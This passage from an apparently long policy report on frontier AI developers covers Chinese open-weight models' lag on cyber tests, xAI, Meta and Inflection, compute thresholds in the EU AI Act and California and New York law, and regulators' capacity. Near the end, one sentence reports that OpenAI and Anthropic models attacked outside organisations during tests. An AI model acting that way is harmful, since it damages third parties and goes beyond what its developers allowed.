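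The lag looks longer in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag in July 2026 at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested one of these models.

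| Test | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
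| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of spring 2026 | 6–7 months |

DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro is three to six months behind in reasoning. Because a developer, two governments and an independent institute agree, the leading Chinese models were probably less than a year behind on these tests. The lag may grow. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will soon repeat the large jumps of two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. But insiders have underestimated Chinese developers before. Fortune reported that when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model so close to the best American ones for at least another six months.

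### Why the gap in know-how may be larger

If American developers stopped, Chinese developers with a four-month lag might need more than four months to take the lead. A follower knows that a capability is possible, can often see which products and tests matter, and can learn from the leader's answers. It would lose all of these advantages once it caught up.

Scores on short tests can also hide weaknesses in longer work. The hardest comparison in AISI's report was a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but did worse on the network than the weaker Sonnet 4.5. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and cannot tell whether the models lacked cyber skills or the ability to sustain a long plan.

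V4-Pro's pre-training used about a tenth of the compute of the largest runs of 2025, so DeepSeek, like the team in Abu Dhabi, would also probably run into unfamiliar failures in a much larger run. If the controls ended, Chinese developers would still need some time to learn to use much larger clusters.

V4-Pro may be more efficient than Opus 4.5, however. On tasks that both models always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These prices include profit margins, so they exaggerate the technical difference, but a team that has worked for years with too few chips has probably learned ways to save compute that richer rivals had less reason to look for.

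### How algorithmic progress adds followers

Followers can catch up with less compute because algorithms and data improve. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of g each year, a result that first took C_0 later takes:

C(t) = C_0 / g^t

where t is the number of years. For a follower with k times less compute than the leader, the resulting delay is:

delay in years = ln(k) / ln(g)

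Estimates of g range from about 3 to about 60. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI and MIT estimated it at roughly 3 by measuring how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. Later estimates based on benchmark scores tend to be higher, and the highest come from comparing the compute used to build successive models that reached the same score.

| Yearly factor g | Compute for a 10^26 FLOP result two years later | Delay with a tenth of the compute |
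|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 25 months |
| 6 | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 15 months |
| 60 | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP | 7 months |

If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of 3 each year, DeepSeek could almost repeat a 10^26 FLOP result two years later with the compute it used for V4-Pro, and so could a South Korean team with 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips for six months. At a factor of 6 per year, the compute used for DeepSeek-V3 or Abu Dhabi's Falcon 180B would be enough. At a factor of 60, 1,000 H200 chips could do the computation in a day, and hundreds of companies and universities would have enough compute.

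The factor of 60 is a poor basis for counting potential developers. It probably includes gains from distillation and from synthetic data produced by larger models. A follower gets those gains only while someone else pays for the larger models. The factor is also based on scores on tests that developers have had time to prepare for, and the table covers only the final run.

Yet V4-Pro lags by three to six months in reasoning, which is less than even a factor of 60 implies for a developer with a tenth of the compute. The closed models it matched may have used less than 10^26 FLOP, or DeepSeek may have better algorithms than its rivals. It is at least as likely that test scores make the models look more similar than they are.

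By the same formula, a control that leaves a developer with a tenth of the compute delays it by roughly one to two years at annual factors between 3 and 6, but does not stop it from reaching a fixed capability. To keep a capability out of reach permanently, a government would have to cut the developer's compute by that factor every year. But Huawei's production is growing, and older Nvidia chips remain in use. The controls have probably helped to keep Chinese companies out of first place, but at least seven of them still train large models, and each year of algorithmic progress makes it easier for others to follow.

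## xAI and Meta: how far money, chips and hiring go

Chinese developers have many engineers but too few chips. Elon Musk's xAI and Facebook's owner Meta could buy chips on a scale few other companies could match and outbid most rivals for staff, so they are good tests of whether money can buy frontier know-how. As a workable cut-off, a developer is at the frontier if its best model scores within three points of the top score on the same version of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index.

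### xAI buys its way in

Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with eleven others, most of whom came from DeepMind, Google, OpenAI or Microsoft. One of them, Jimmy Ba, had co-invented Adam, the algorithm most developers then used to adjust a model's parameters. xAI is therefore a test of what money can do for an experienced team. Its first model, Grok-1, appeared that November and was clearly weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4.

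xAI then raised $6 billion in May 2024 and the same again in December. In Memphis it installed 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in about four months, in a cluster called Colossus. *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)* (2025), a forum post, puts the price of a cluster that size at $5–7 billion. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model whose training compute Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP.

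xAI released Grok 4 that July, 28 months after the company was founded. By then it had doubled its clusters to 200,000 chips, according to Notebookcheck. Grok 4 scored 15.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles whose rules a model has to work out from a few examples. The previous best was about 8%. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reported that Grok 4 also had the highest score on the Intelligence Index.

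The same route would now cost far more. The forum post estimates that a leading cluster for 2026 has 400,000 newer chips, draws a gigawatt and costs $35–45 billion, and that the buildings take at least nine months and the hardware another two or three. It concludes that only five companies, all American, had both frontier compute and the aim of building human-level AI, and that a company without a record of success could hardly raise enough money to join them. This conclusion seems right about the largest clusters, but it was less accurate as a forecast of test scores, because Moonshot's Kimi K3 was almost level with xAI's best model a year later.

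### Falling back

xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026 and later renamed SpaceXAI, did not stay in front. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) shows how far it had slipped and how fast it recovered. Grok 4.3 scored 38 on the version of the index in use that August, Grok 4.5 scored 56, and Grok 4.6 scored 61. That put Grok 4.6 level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and two points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.

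The recovery was brief. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7 in September, and Musk rated it about equal to Claude Opus 5, according to IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). By then Anthropic and OpenAI had newer models. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of its index in October, those two companies held the top five places. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was sixth with 50, so Grok 4.7 was at least eight points behind the leader.

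Votes on Arena, a website where users choose between two anonymous answers, allow a more exact comparison. In late November, IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) listed Grok 4.7 in 29th place for front-end coding, with a rating of 1639 against 1822 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. On this kind of scale, a model that trails by d points should win the following share of votes:

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(d / 400))

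With a gap of 183 points, the lower-rated model would be expected to win about 26% of head-to-head comparisons. Models from Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Tencent all ranked above Grok 4.7. The ranking covers only front-end coding. Musk had said that Grok 4.7's handling of images and other media still needed fixing.

A shortage of chips is a poor explanation for the decline. SpaceXAI had the least compute of the five American developers at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI reports that SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Renting may pay better than training, but a company held back mainly by chips would be unlikely to rent them to its rivals.

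Staff and software are more likely causes. Six of Musk's eleven xAI co-founders had left by February 2026. The company also replaced standard programs for reinforcement learning and for running models with its own, written in C and C++ with help from engineers at Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business. In mid-September Musk expected Grok 4.8 to finish training within the week. On 10 November it had completed pre-training but was still in reinforcement learning, and Musk called it "not as good" as Opus 5.5, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). The new software may help later. Musk predicts that Grok 5 will overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months, but there is reason to doubt his schedules. In June he promised a model "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5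 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026).

### Meta starts again

Money and chips were not enough to make Llama 4 a success, even though Meta also had a large laboratory and had trained several generations of models. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised second place on Arena, but it had earned that rank with an experimental version, tuned for conversation, that it did not release. Many developers found the released models disappointing, and Meta postponed the largest one.

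One possible reason is that Meta had lost the people with the experience. By May 2025, eleven of the fourteen researchers who wrote the first Llama paper had left, including two who co-founded Mistral.

Meta responded by spending heavily on a new team. It invested $14 billion in Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. It reportedly offered some researchers at rival companies more than $100 million each. A few recruits went back to OpenAI within weeks, but most stayed long enough to build the unit's first model, which Meta presented in *Introducing Muse Spark* in April 2026.

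Meta released two more versions by September, when Muse Spark 1.3 was five points behind the leaders. It released the larger Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full in October. *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push* (Griffin, 2026) describes the October release as a test of the whole effort and quotes Wang calling both models "true frontier models". Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier* gives Muse Wonder Full a score of 56 on the Intelligence Index, two points behind Opus 5.5 and three ahead of GPT-6 Astra. By the three-point cut-off, Meta had reached the frontier about sixteen months after the Scale deal.

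Two weeks later the same model was outside the cut-off, with a score of at most 50 on version 5 of the index, against 58 for Opus 5.5. The new version gives more weight to difficult coding and science and drops GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks on which Muse Wonder Full had come second. The model still led one of the nine remaining tests, which covers knowledge work. In Arena's overall ranking in late November, Muse Wonder was 15 points behind the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a gap that implies Muse Wonder would win about 48% of votes between the two. Arena measures what users like, so Meta seems to be at the frontier for everyday assistance and somewhat behind in technical work.

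Meta's compute grew at the same time, so hiring does not explain all of its progress. *Muse Wonder* (2026) reports that Meta trained the new models at Prometheus, a gigawatt-scale data centre. Meta also compared Muse Wonder Full with Muse Spark 1.3 on tasks it had and had not targeted in post-training. At the same score on the targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted ones, which Meta attributes to a larger and stronger base model. If that is correct, a good team with little compute could match a leader on the tasks it targets and still have a less versatile model. The comparison is Meta's own and covers only two models.

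### Inflection leaves

Inflection AI had an experienced team and more than a billion dollars, but it gave up within two years. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started it in 2022 with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman. The company raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 and trained Inflection-2 that autumn using about 10^25 FLOP. In March 2024 it claimed that Inflection-2.5 came close to GPT-4 using 40% of the training compute.

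Twelve days later, Suleyman and Simonyan left for Microsoft, and most of the staff of about 70 followed. Microsoft paid Inflection roughly $650 million, largely for a licence to its models. Inflection's chatbot had about a million daily users but earned little, and the next model would have cost much more than the last. Britain's competition authority treated the hiring as a merger, although Microsoft did not buy the company. The founders of two other start-ups, Adept and Character.AI, made similar moves to Amazon and Google that summer.

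The number of independent developers fell each time, but most of the experienced people took their know-how to a larger company. A regulator who counted only companies would record an exit and miss that move. Meta could survive the failure of Llama 4 because its advertising income paid for another attempt, while Inflection had no such income.

### How know-how moves between companies

Hiring is the fastest way to acquire know-how, and California law does little to slow it because agreements not to join a competitor are generally void there. Companies can still sue over trade secrets, as xAI did in September 2025, when it alleged that OpenAI had recruited xAI's staff to obtain confidential information. OpenAI denied this. Even if a court orders an engineer to return files, the engineer will still know how to rescue a failing training run.

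People who leave to found companies can create a new developer without weakening the old one much. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 and Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. In late November, a small model from Thinking Machines ranked one place above Grok 4.7 in Arena's front-end coding list, but its three-point lead was too small to show which model was better. The forum post is more pessimistic about Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded and which had raised $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. The post argues that even if the company found an important method first, the idea would leak or competitors would rediscover it while the company was still building a cluster.

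Published techniques become available to every developer at once, but they were not enough to make Llama 4 a success. Meta trained the model as a mixture of experts and with 8-bit numbers, two techniques that DeepSeek had already described, and was still disappointed with the result.

Scale AI prepared training data for several competing developers, so it could learn what each was trying to improve. After Meta invested in Scale, Google and OpenAI moved to end their work with it, which suggests that they took the risk of exposing their plans seriously. Suppliers can also provide experience that a developer lacks. For example, SpaceXAI added data from the coding assistant Cursor when it trained Grok 4.5.

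### When models do the research

Leading developers, including Anthropic, report that models now write most of their code. This could reduce the number of frontier developers or increase it.

The argument for expecting fewer developers is that leaders can use their best models before anyone else, and run more copies of them, to help build the next ones. SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.6 on worked examples that Grok 4.5 had regenerated, according to The Free Press Journal's *SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.6 With Focus On Agentic AI*. Developers with more money can also pay for better assistance from the same model. Artificial Analysis found that Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which costs ten times as much per task.

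The argument for expecting more developers is that newcomers can rent these assistants instead of competing for scarce experts. GPT-6.1 Sol scores within four points of Opus 5.5 at about an eighth of the cost. Detailed training logs, such as those from Abu Dhabi, could help a model diagnose failures that used to require an experienced engineer.

This argument depends on newcomers having access to the leading models. On 70 scientific research tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 63%, while the best open-weight model, which anyone could download, succeeded in 13%. A newcomer that can rent Astra has an assistant only slightly worse than the one OpenAI's own staff use, unless OpenAI is keeping a much better model to itself. If the leading developers refused to serve potential rivals, the newcomer would have to rely on a far weaker model.

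Current AI assistants need expert supervision. In a test on real software projects, the top-scoring model, Opus 5.5, produced changes that a project's maintainer would accept in 46% of tasks. A team without experts would struggle to tell which changes were acceptable, and one undetected error in a long training run can waste weeks.

The share of code that models write says little about how much faster research becomes. If coding takes up a fraction f of the work and a model makes it k times faster, the overall gain is:

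speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f / k)

If coding is 40% of the work and becomes five times faster, research as a whole becomes 1.47 times faster. Even instant coding would make it only 1.67 times faster. Developers' own estimates of the speedup are also unreliable. In a 2025 randomised trial by METR, a group that tests AI models, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. Those tools were much weaker than today's, but developers may still misjudge how much AI helps them.

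Much of the remaining work is running experiments, which takes chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate whether extra research labour can make up for scarce compute. It can in one version of their model, but mostly cannot in another that allows for experiments growing along with the largest models. If the second version is right, coding models will increase the number of developers behind the frontier by making expertise cheaper, but the cost of experiments will keep the number at the frontier small.

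The record of 2026 does not strongly support either argument. SpaceXAI had a coding model close to the best in August but still fell behind, so owning a good assistant did not secure its position. Meta came within two points of the leader in October, which would have been difficult if the leaders' advantage were already growing quickly. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 took first place from Gemini 4 Carbon with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, so no single company was pulling far ahead. The other argument lacks a well-documented case of a team without experienced people using AI to reach the frontier.

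## The EU AI Act and US state laws: which developers they reach

Lawmakers have to write rules before they know whether AI will raise or lower the number of frontier developers, so they need a test that a company can apply to itself in advance. The European Union bases its test on how much compute was used to train a model. California and New York also start with compute, but reserve their heaviest duties for companies with large revenues.

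### Two tiers in Europe

The EU AI Act puts general-purpose models into two tiers, and the lower tier is broad. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text, though it allows exceptions both for models that meet these criteria and for models that don't. Training a model with a billion parameters takes roughly 10^23 FLOP. The provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name, has to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

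The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to fall into this tier. Its provider must test it (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines that hold it. Open-source models are exempt from some lower-tier duties but no upper-tier ones.

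Pre-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% short of the threshold. But the threshold applies to cumulative compute, so another 3 × 10^23 FLOP of post-training would take the model over it. DeepSeek's post-training, which involved training several specialist models and then teaching a single model to imitate them, probably took more than that, though outsiders cannot be sure.

The EU AI Act's rules for model providers don't reach most companies that adapt someone else's model. These companies become providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, and even then they only have to document their own changes. The fine-tuning of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in *SLAI T-Rex* used about 1/38,000 as many tokens as the original pre-training, far below that threshold. A compute ratio is easy to apply, but it would miss a modification that removes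 a model's safeguards and uses little compute. One of six outside studies that the European Commission (2025) released proposes looking at changes in the model's behaviour instead.

### Getting onto the list and off it

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model crosses 10^25 FLOP, or after it becomes known that the model will. Developers plan the compute for a large run in advance, so the Commission should often hear about a model before its training ends, which is an advantage over counts that rely on released models. But the Act covers only models on the EU market. These include models a company uses internally to provide a service to others, but probably not a model it keeps purely for its own research.

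The provider can argue in its notification that the model is not among the most capable despite its compute, or that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the date the model crossed the threshold, so a provider that ignores them while waiting for the decision takes a considerable risk. Mistral might have a good case if Mistral Large 4 turned out to be above the threshold, since the model scores 26 on version 5 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5.

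The Commission can also designate a model that stayed below 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. It has said that a model's autonomy or use of tools can determine whether it is designated. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives new reasons. Designation would let the Commission reach an efficient developer that stays just under the threshold, but it is slower than the presumption because the Commission itself has to notice the model, collect the evidence and defend the decision.

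Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission's page on the article links to its guidelines but not to a list, and it is unclear whether the Commission has published one. Outsiders therefore have to use compute estimates to work out which developers are in the upper tier.

### A threshold from 2023

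The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, and must do so when technology requires it. France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a revision. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) noted that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably exceed it in the following months.

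There is a good argument for raising the threshold, since the largest training runs probably passed ten times its current level in 2025. A tenfold increase would probably release Mistral, if the upper tier covers it at all, but it would also release DeepSeek, which estimates that V4-Pro is only three to six months behind the leaders in reasoning. A change meant to help European developers behind the frontier would therefore also free a Chinese developer that is probably closer to it. The Commission could prevent this by designating V4-Pro individually, but that would bring back the case-by-case work that the threshold was supposed to avoid.

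### Enforcement since August 2026

The upper-tier duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information and model access, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* reports that the Commission can also bring in independent experts to evaluate a model.

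Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At September 2026 revenue rates, the maximum would be nearly $2 billion for Anthropic and no more than about $30 million for DeepSeek, whose revenue is uncertain.

The AI Office, the Commission's department for these rules, prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues", which depend on providers' cooperation. In March 2026, an official complained that larger providers hesitated to share information while some smaller ones were forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

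The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets, one about safety and security, sent to developers including some of the most advanced, and another sent to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in the dialogues. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers in the upper tier had to answer additional questions about their duties there. The figure of 30 gives some idea of how many companies the lower tier covers, though it excludes those that had cooperated.

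The Act applies to foreign companies too. A provider outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative there, and offering a model for download counts as putting it on the market. The Act therefore formally covers the open-weight models of DeepSeek, Moonshot and LG, but Chinese providers have done little to comply. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a survey by an Irish research group, found only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, with a public summary of its training data. According to AIAL, summaries were very hard to find even for American companies, so the survey may have missed some, but probably not enough to change the overall result.

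An order to withdraw a model would also be less effective if its weights are open. The Commission could stop Z.ai from offering GLM-5.3-Flash in Europe and pursue, one by one, the many companies that resell it, but it could not recall the copies people had already downloaded. The threat of withdrawal is therefore strongest against developers that keep their weights private and have many European customers, which in practice means the leading American developers.

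### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The company is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

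All frontier developers must publish basic information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models, which partly covers models they have not released. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is small for a company that spends billions of dollars every month, so the law relies more on publicity and whistleblower protection.

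New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and models distilled from them at a cost above $5 million. The final law, negotiated with Governor Kathy Hochul, uses tests close to California's two. Large developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours and face penalties of up to $3 million for each repeat violation.

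California does not require covered developers to register, so the public has to infer who they are from the frameworks that companies publish. New York comes closer to a register, because large developers must file a statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois has its own frontier AI measure, SB 315, so companies may soon have to check three states' definitions.

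### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan make the fullest case for entity-based rules in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. An entity-based rule covers a company because of its size, revenue or spending, and applies to everything relevant that the company does. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that many of the risks come from how a developer protects its weights, what it does with unreleased models, and how it decides that a model is safe, and that a rule that starts with one finished model handles these risks badly. They suggest spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger, partly because it would spare small companies that train one large model.

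Technical changes since 2023 have made training compute a less reliable measure of a model's ability. Training thresholds don't count the compute that reasoning models use to work out an answer, and distillation lets a developer build a capable model with a much smaller training run. DeepSeek-V4-Pro probably used about a tenth of the compute of the previous year's largest training runs, yet it was less than a year behind the leading models on most tests.

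*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom asked for advice, warns that general measures of a company's size are a poor guide to what its models can do. It considers training compute a useful first filter, because developers can estimate it before training and regulators can easily use it to decide which developers to examine more closely. It recommends combining compute with other information, such as a model's measured capabilities and its effects after release. SB 53 follows the report in using compute first, but its second filter is revenue, which is much easier to measure than capabilities or effects but has little to do with danger.

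Revenue and spending tests can give very different results. DeepSeek's annualised revenue in September 2026 was between $500 million and $1 billion, so its 2025 revenue may well have been below $500 million. But DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax together raised about $27 billion in the first eight months of 2026. If they spend even a fifth of that on research in a year, they would average more than $1 billion each. A spending test would therefore cover developers funded by investors or governments long before a revenue test did.

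A threshold based on spending on frontier research would be harder to apply than one based on revenue or compute. Revenue appears in audited accounts and compute in training logs, but the regulator would have to define "spending on frontier research," and companies would have to work out which of their costs fit the definition. Google and Meta do not publish the share of their AI chips that goes to their AI labs. A company near the limit could move research costs to a subsidiary or classify them as the cost of an ordinary product.

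### Ten developers under the same tests

The table applies the tests to ten developers. New York's tests are close enough to California's that the two states share columns. The entries cover only the thresholds, not whether a government could enforce its rules against a company abroad.

| Developer | Above 10^25 FLOP (EU upper tier) | Above 10^26 FLOP (California, New York) | Revenue above $500 million in 2025 |
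|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Almost certainly | Very likely | Yes |
| Anthropic | Almost certainly | Very likely | Yes |
| Google | Yes (Gemini Ultra) | Very likely | Yes |
| Meta | Yes (Llama 3.1 405B) | Likely | Yes |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Yes (Grok-3) | Yes (Grok-3) | Yes, counting SpaceX |
| Mistral | Cannot be established | Unlikely | Cannot be established |
| DeepSeek | Probably (V4-Pro) | No for V4-Pro | Cannot be established |
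| Alibaba | Cannot be established | Cannot be established | Yes |
| Moonshot | Cannot be established | Cannot be established | Cannot be established |
| LG | Cannot be established | Unlikely | Yes, counting the LG group |

The "yes" entries for Google and SpaceXAI rest on outside estimates of compute, while Meta published its own figure for Llama 3.1 405B. For Mistral, the published figures allow a rough check. Mistral Large 3 has 41 billion active parameters, so by the usual rule of thumb it would reach the European threshold at this many tokens:

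10^25 / (6 × 41 × 10^9) ≈ 41 × 10^12

DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, so 41 trillion is high but not unreasonable. Mistral's 3,000 H200 chips, running at 35% of peak speed, could have trained on that many tokens in just under four months. They would have needed about three years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Mistral may have used more chips for Mistral Large 4, but probably not ten times as many.

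The heavier state duties most likely apply only to the five American developers on the list, with Alibaba the main uncertainty. Epoch AI identified the same five by their chips. The European upper tier covers at least those five, probably DeepSeek, and possibly all ten. The difference comes mostly from the European threshold, which is ten times lower, rather than from disagreement about who is at the frontier.

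### Who falls outside

The team in Abu Dhabi meets none of the upper-tier tests. Pre-training its largest K2-Horizon model took about a fifth of the compute set as the European threshold. Its exclusion seems right for now, because its models are well behind the frontier. It would be more concerning if the Emirates gave the team fifty times as many chips, since a regulator might first receive formal notice only when a much larger run was about to start. The European notification would still come before release, but only if the team planned to offer the model in the EU.

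South Korea's planned state-backed frontier company could pass 10^26 FLOP within six months using 10,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, which would make it a frontier developer under California's law. But as a new company it would have no revenue from the previous year, so it would have only the lighter duties unless California counted the revenue of a corporate partner that controlled it. The EU's rules would probably not apply until the company put a model on the market there. The start-up Safe Superintelligence is in a similar position, because it could in principle train a very large model before selling anything.

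The AI Act also exempts AI that serves only military, defence or national security purposes, so a government could train its own frontier model in secret with no duty to notify anyone. None of these laws covers potential developers, because there is nothing to measure until a company begins a large training run. Controls on chips can reach such a company earlier, but they depend on who sells the chips.

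### How many developers a regulator can watch

A law can cover more companies than its regulator can closely supervise. The EU added 38 people to the AI Office as enforcement began, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. Suppose each developer needs four full-time staff to follow its training plans, read its risk assessments and check its tests. Then 38 people could supervise nine developers, or fewer if some of them also had to deal with deepfakes and training-data summaries. If they were spread over the 30 or more companies that received the second set of requests, each company would get about one person, who could check whether a document exists but could hardly judge whether a claim about a model's abilities is true.

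The Office can also draw on the staff it already had, a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Panel members have other jobs, so they are better suited to occasional evaluations than to daily supervision. The Office has asked experts for advice on embedded evaluations of the most advanced models through the European Commission's *Call for participants*. If "embedded" means that evaluators work inside a developer, these evaluations would give the Office much better information but use more staff per company than any method it has tried.

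Without that access, regulators rely heavily on what developers tell them. An open letter to EU leaders in November, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. It called for the capacity to verify those declarations, including how much compute a provider has used. The request is reasonable, because a threshold that only developers can measure will reliably catch only those who report honestly. Verification also requires engineers who can read the logs of a large cluster, and the supervised companies compete for the same people.

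Recent events suggest that even fewer companies get serious attention. After AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked outside organisations during tests, the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, how Europe was affected and what they had changed. This narrow focus made sense because only those two had caused such prominent incidents. But a regulator with a few dozen specialists can probably supervise five to ten developers closely. That is enough for the five American leaders and the strongest Chinese followers, provided the Chinese companies cooperate, but not for all the companies whose models will pass 10^25 FLOP by 2028 if forecasts of the number of such models are roughly right.

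### Errors in both directions

Every threshold covers some developers that pose little danger and misses others that pose more. The tests differ in which error they tend to make:

| Test | Covers without much need | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 10^25 FLOP | Models far behind the frontier, more of them each year | Efficient or distilled models just below the line |
| Fixed, 10^26 FLOP | Few today, more later | Close followers such as DeepSeek |
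| Relative, a tenth of the largest run | Very few | Close followers, whenever the leader makes a big jump |
| 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Almost none | State-funded developers and start-ups without sales |
| Spending on AI research | Large companies with modest models | Cheap followers that copy the leaders' methods |

A relative threshold keeps the regulator's workload steady, but unlike a fixed threshold, it requires the regulator to know the size of the largest training run, which the leading developers no longer publish. If the largest run grew from 10^26 FLOP in 2025 by Epoch AI's median factor of 4.6, the cut-off for 2026 would be about 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Few people would object to excluding Llama 3.1 405B, but this cut-off would also exclude V4-Pro.

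The harm from each error depends on what the rule requires. A needless notification requires some paperwork, and the European rebuttal procedure can correct the mistake afterwards. A needless programme of outside evaluations could take a small developer months. Missing a developer is usually worse, because the regulator may learn of the mistake only after an incident. A low threshold therefore makes sense for duties that are easy to meet, such as notifying the regulator and reporting incidents. Applying these duties at 10^25 FLOP would be sensible even if most of the models turn out to be harmless.

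Compute is a reasonable basis for listing candidates for close supervision, but a poor one for choosing among them. V4-Pro, for example, is far more capable than Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, but used less compute. A regulator able to supervise ten developers would do better to choose them by test results and by what their models can do on their own, and to treat spending as a warning that a new developer is coming. The Commission's power to designate individual models already allows something close to this. California would have to change its law, and SB 53 provides for a state department to recommend new definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

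## Voluntary accords and the US–China dialogue: how many parties are enough

A voluntary agreement covers only the parties that sign it, while a law covers every company that meets its criteria. But a handful of parties can write an agreement in days and start with the developers that matter most. How much it achieves depends on its aim and on how far the closest non-signatory is behind the signatories.

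### The White House accord

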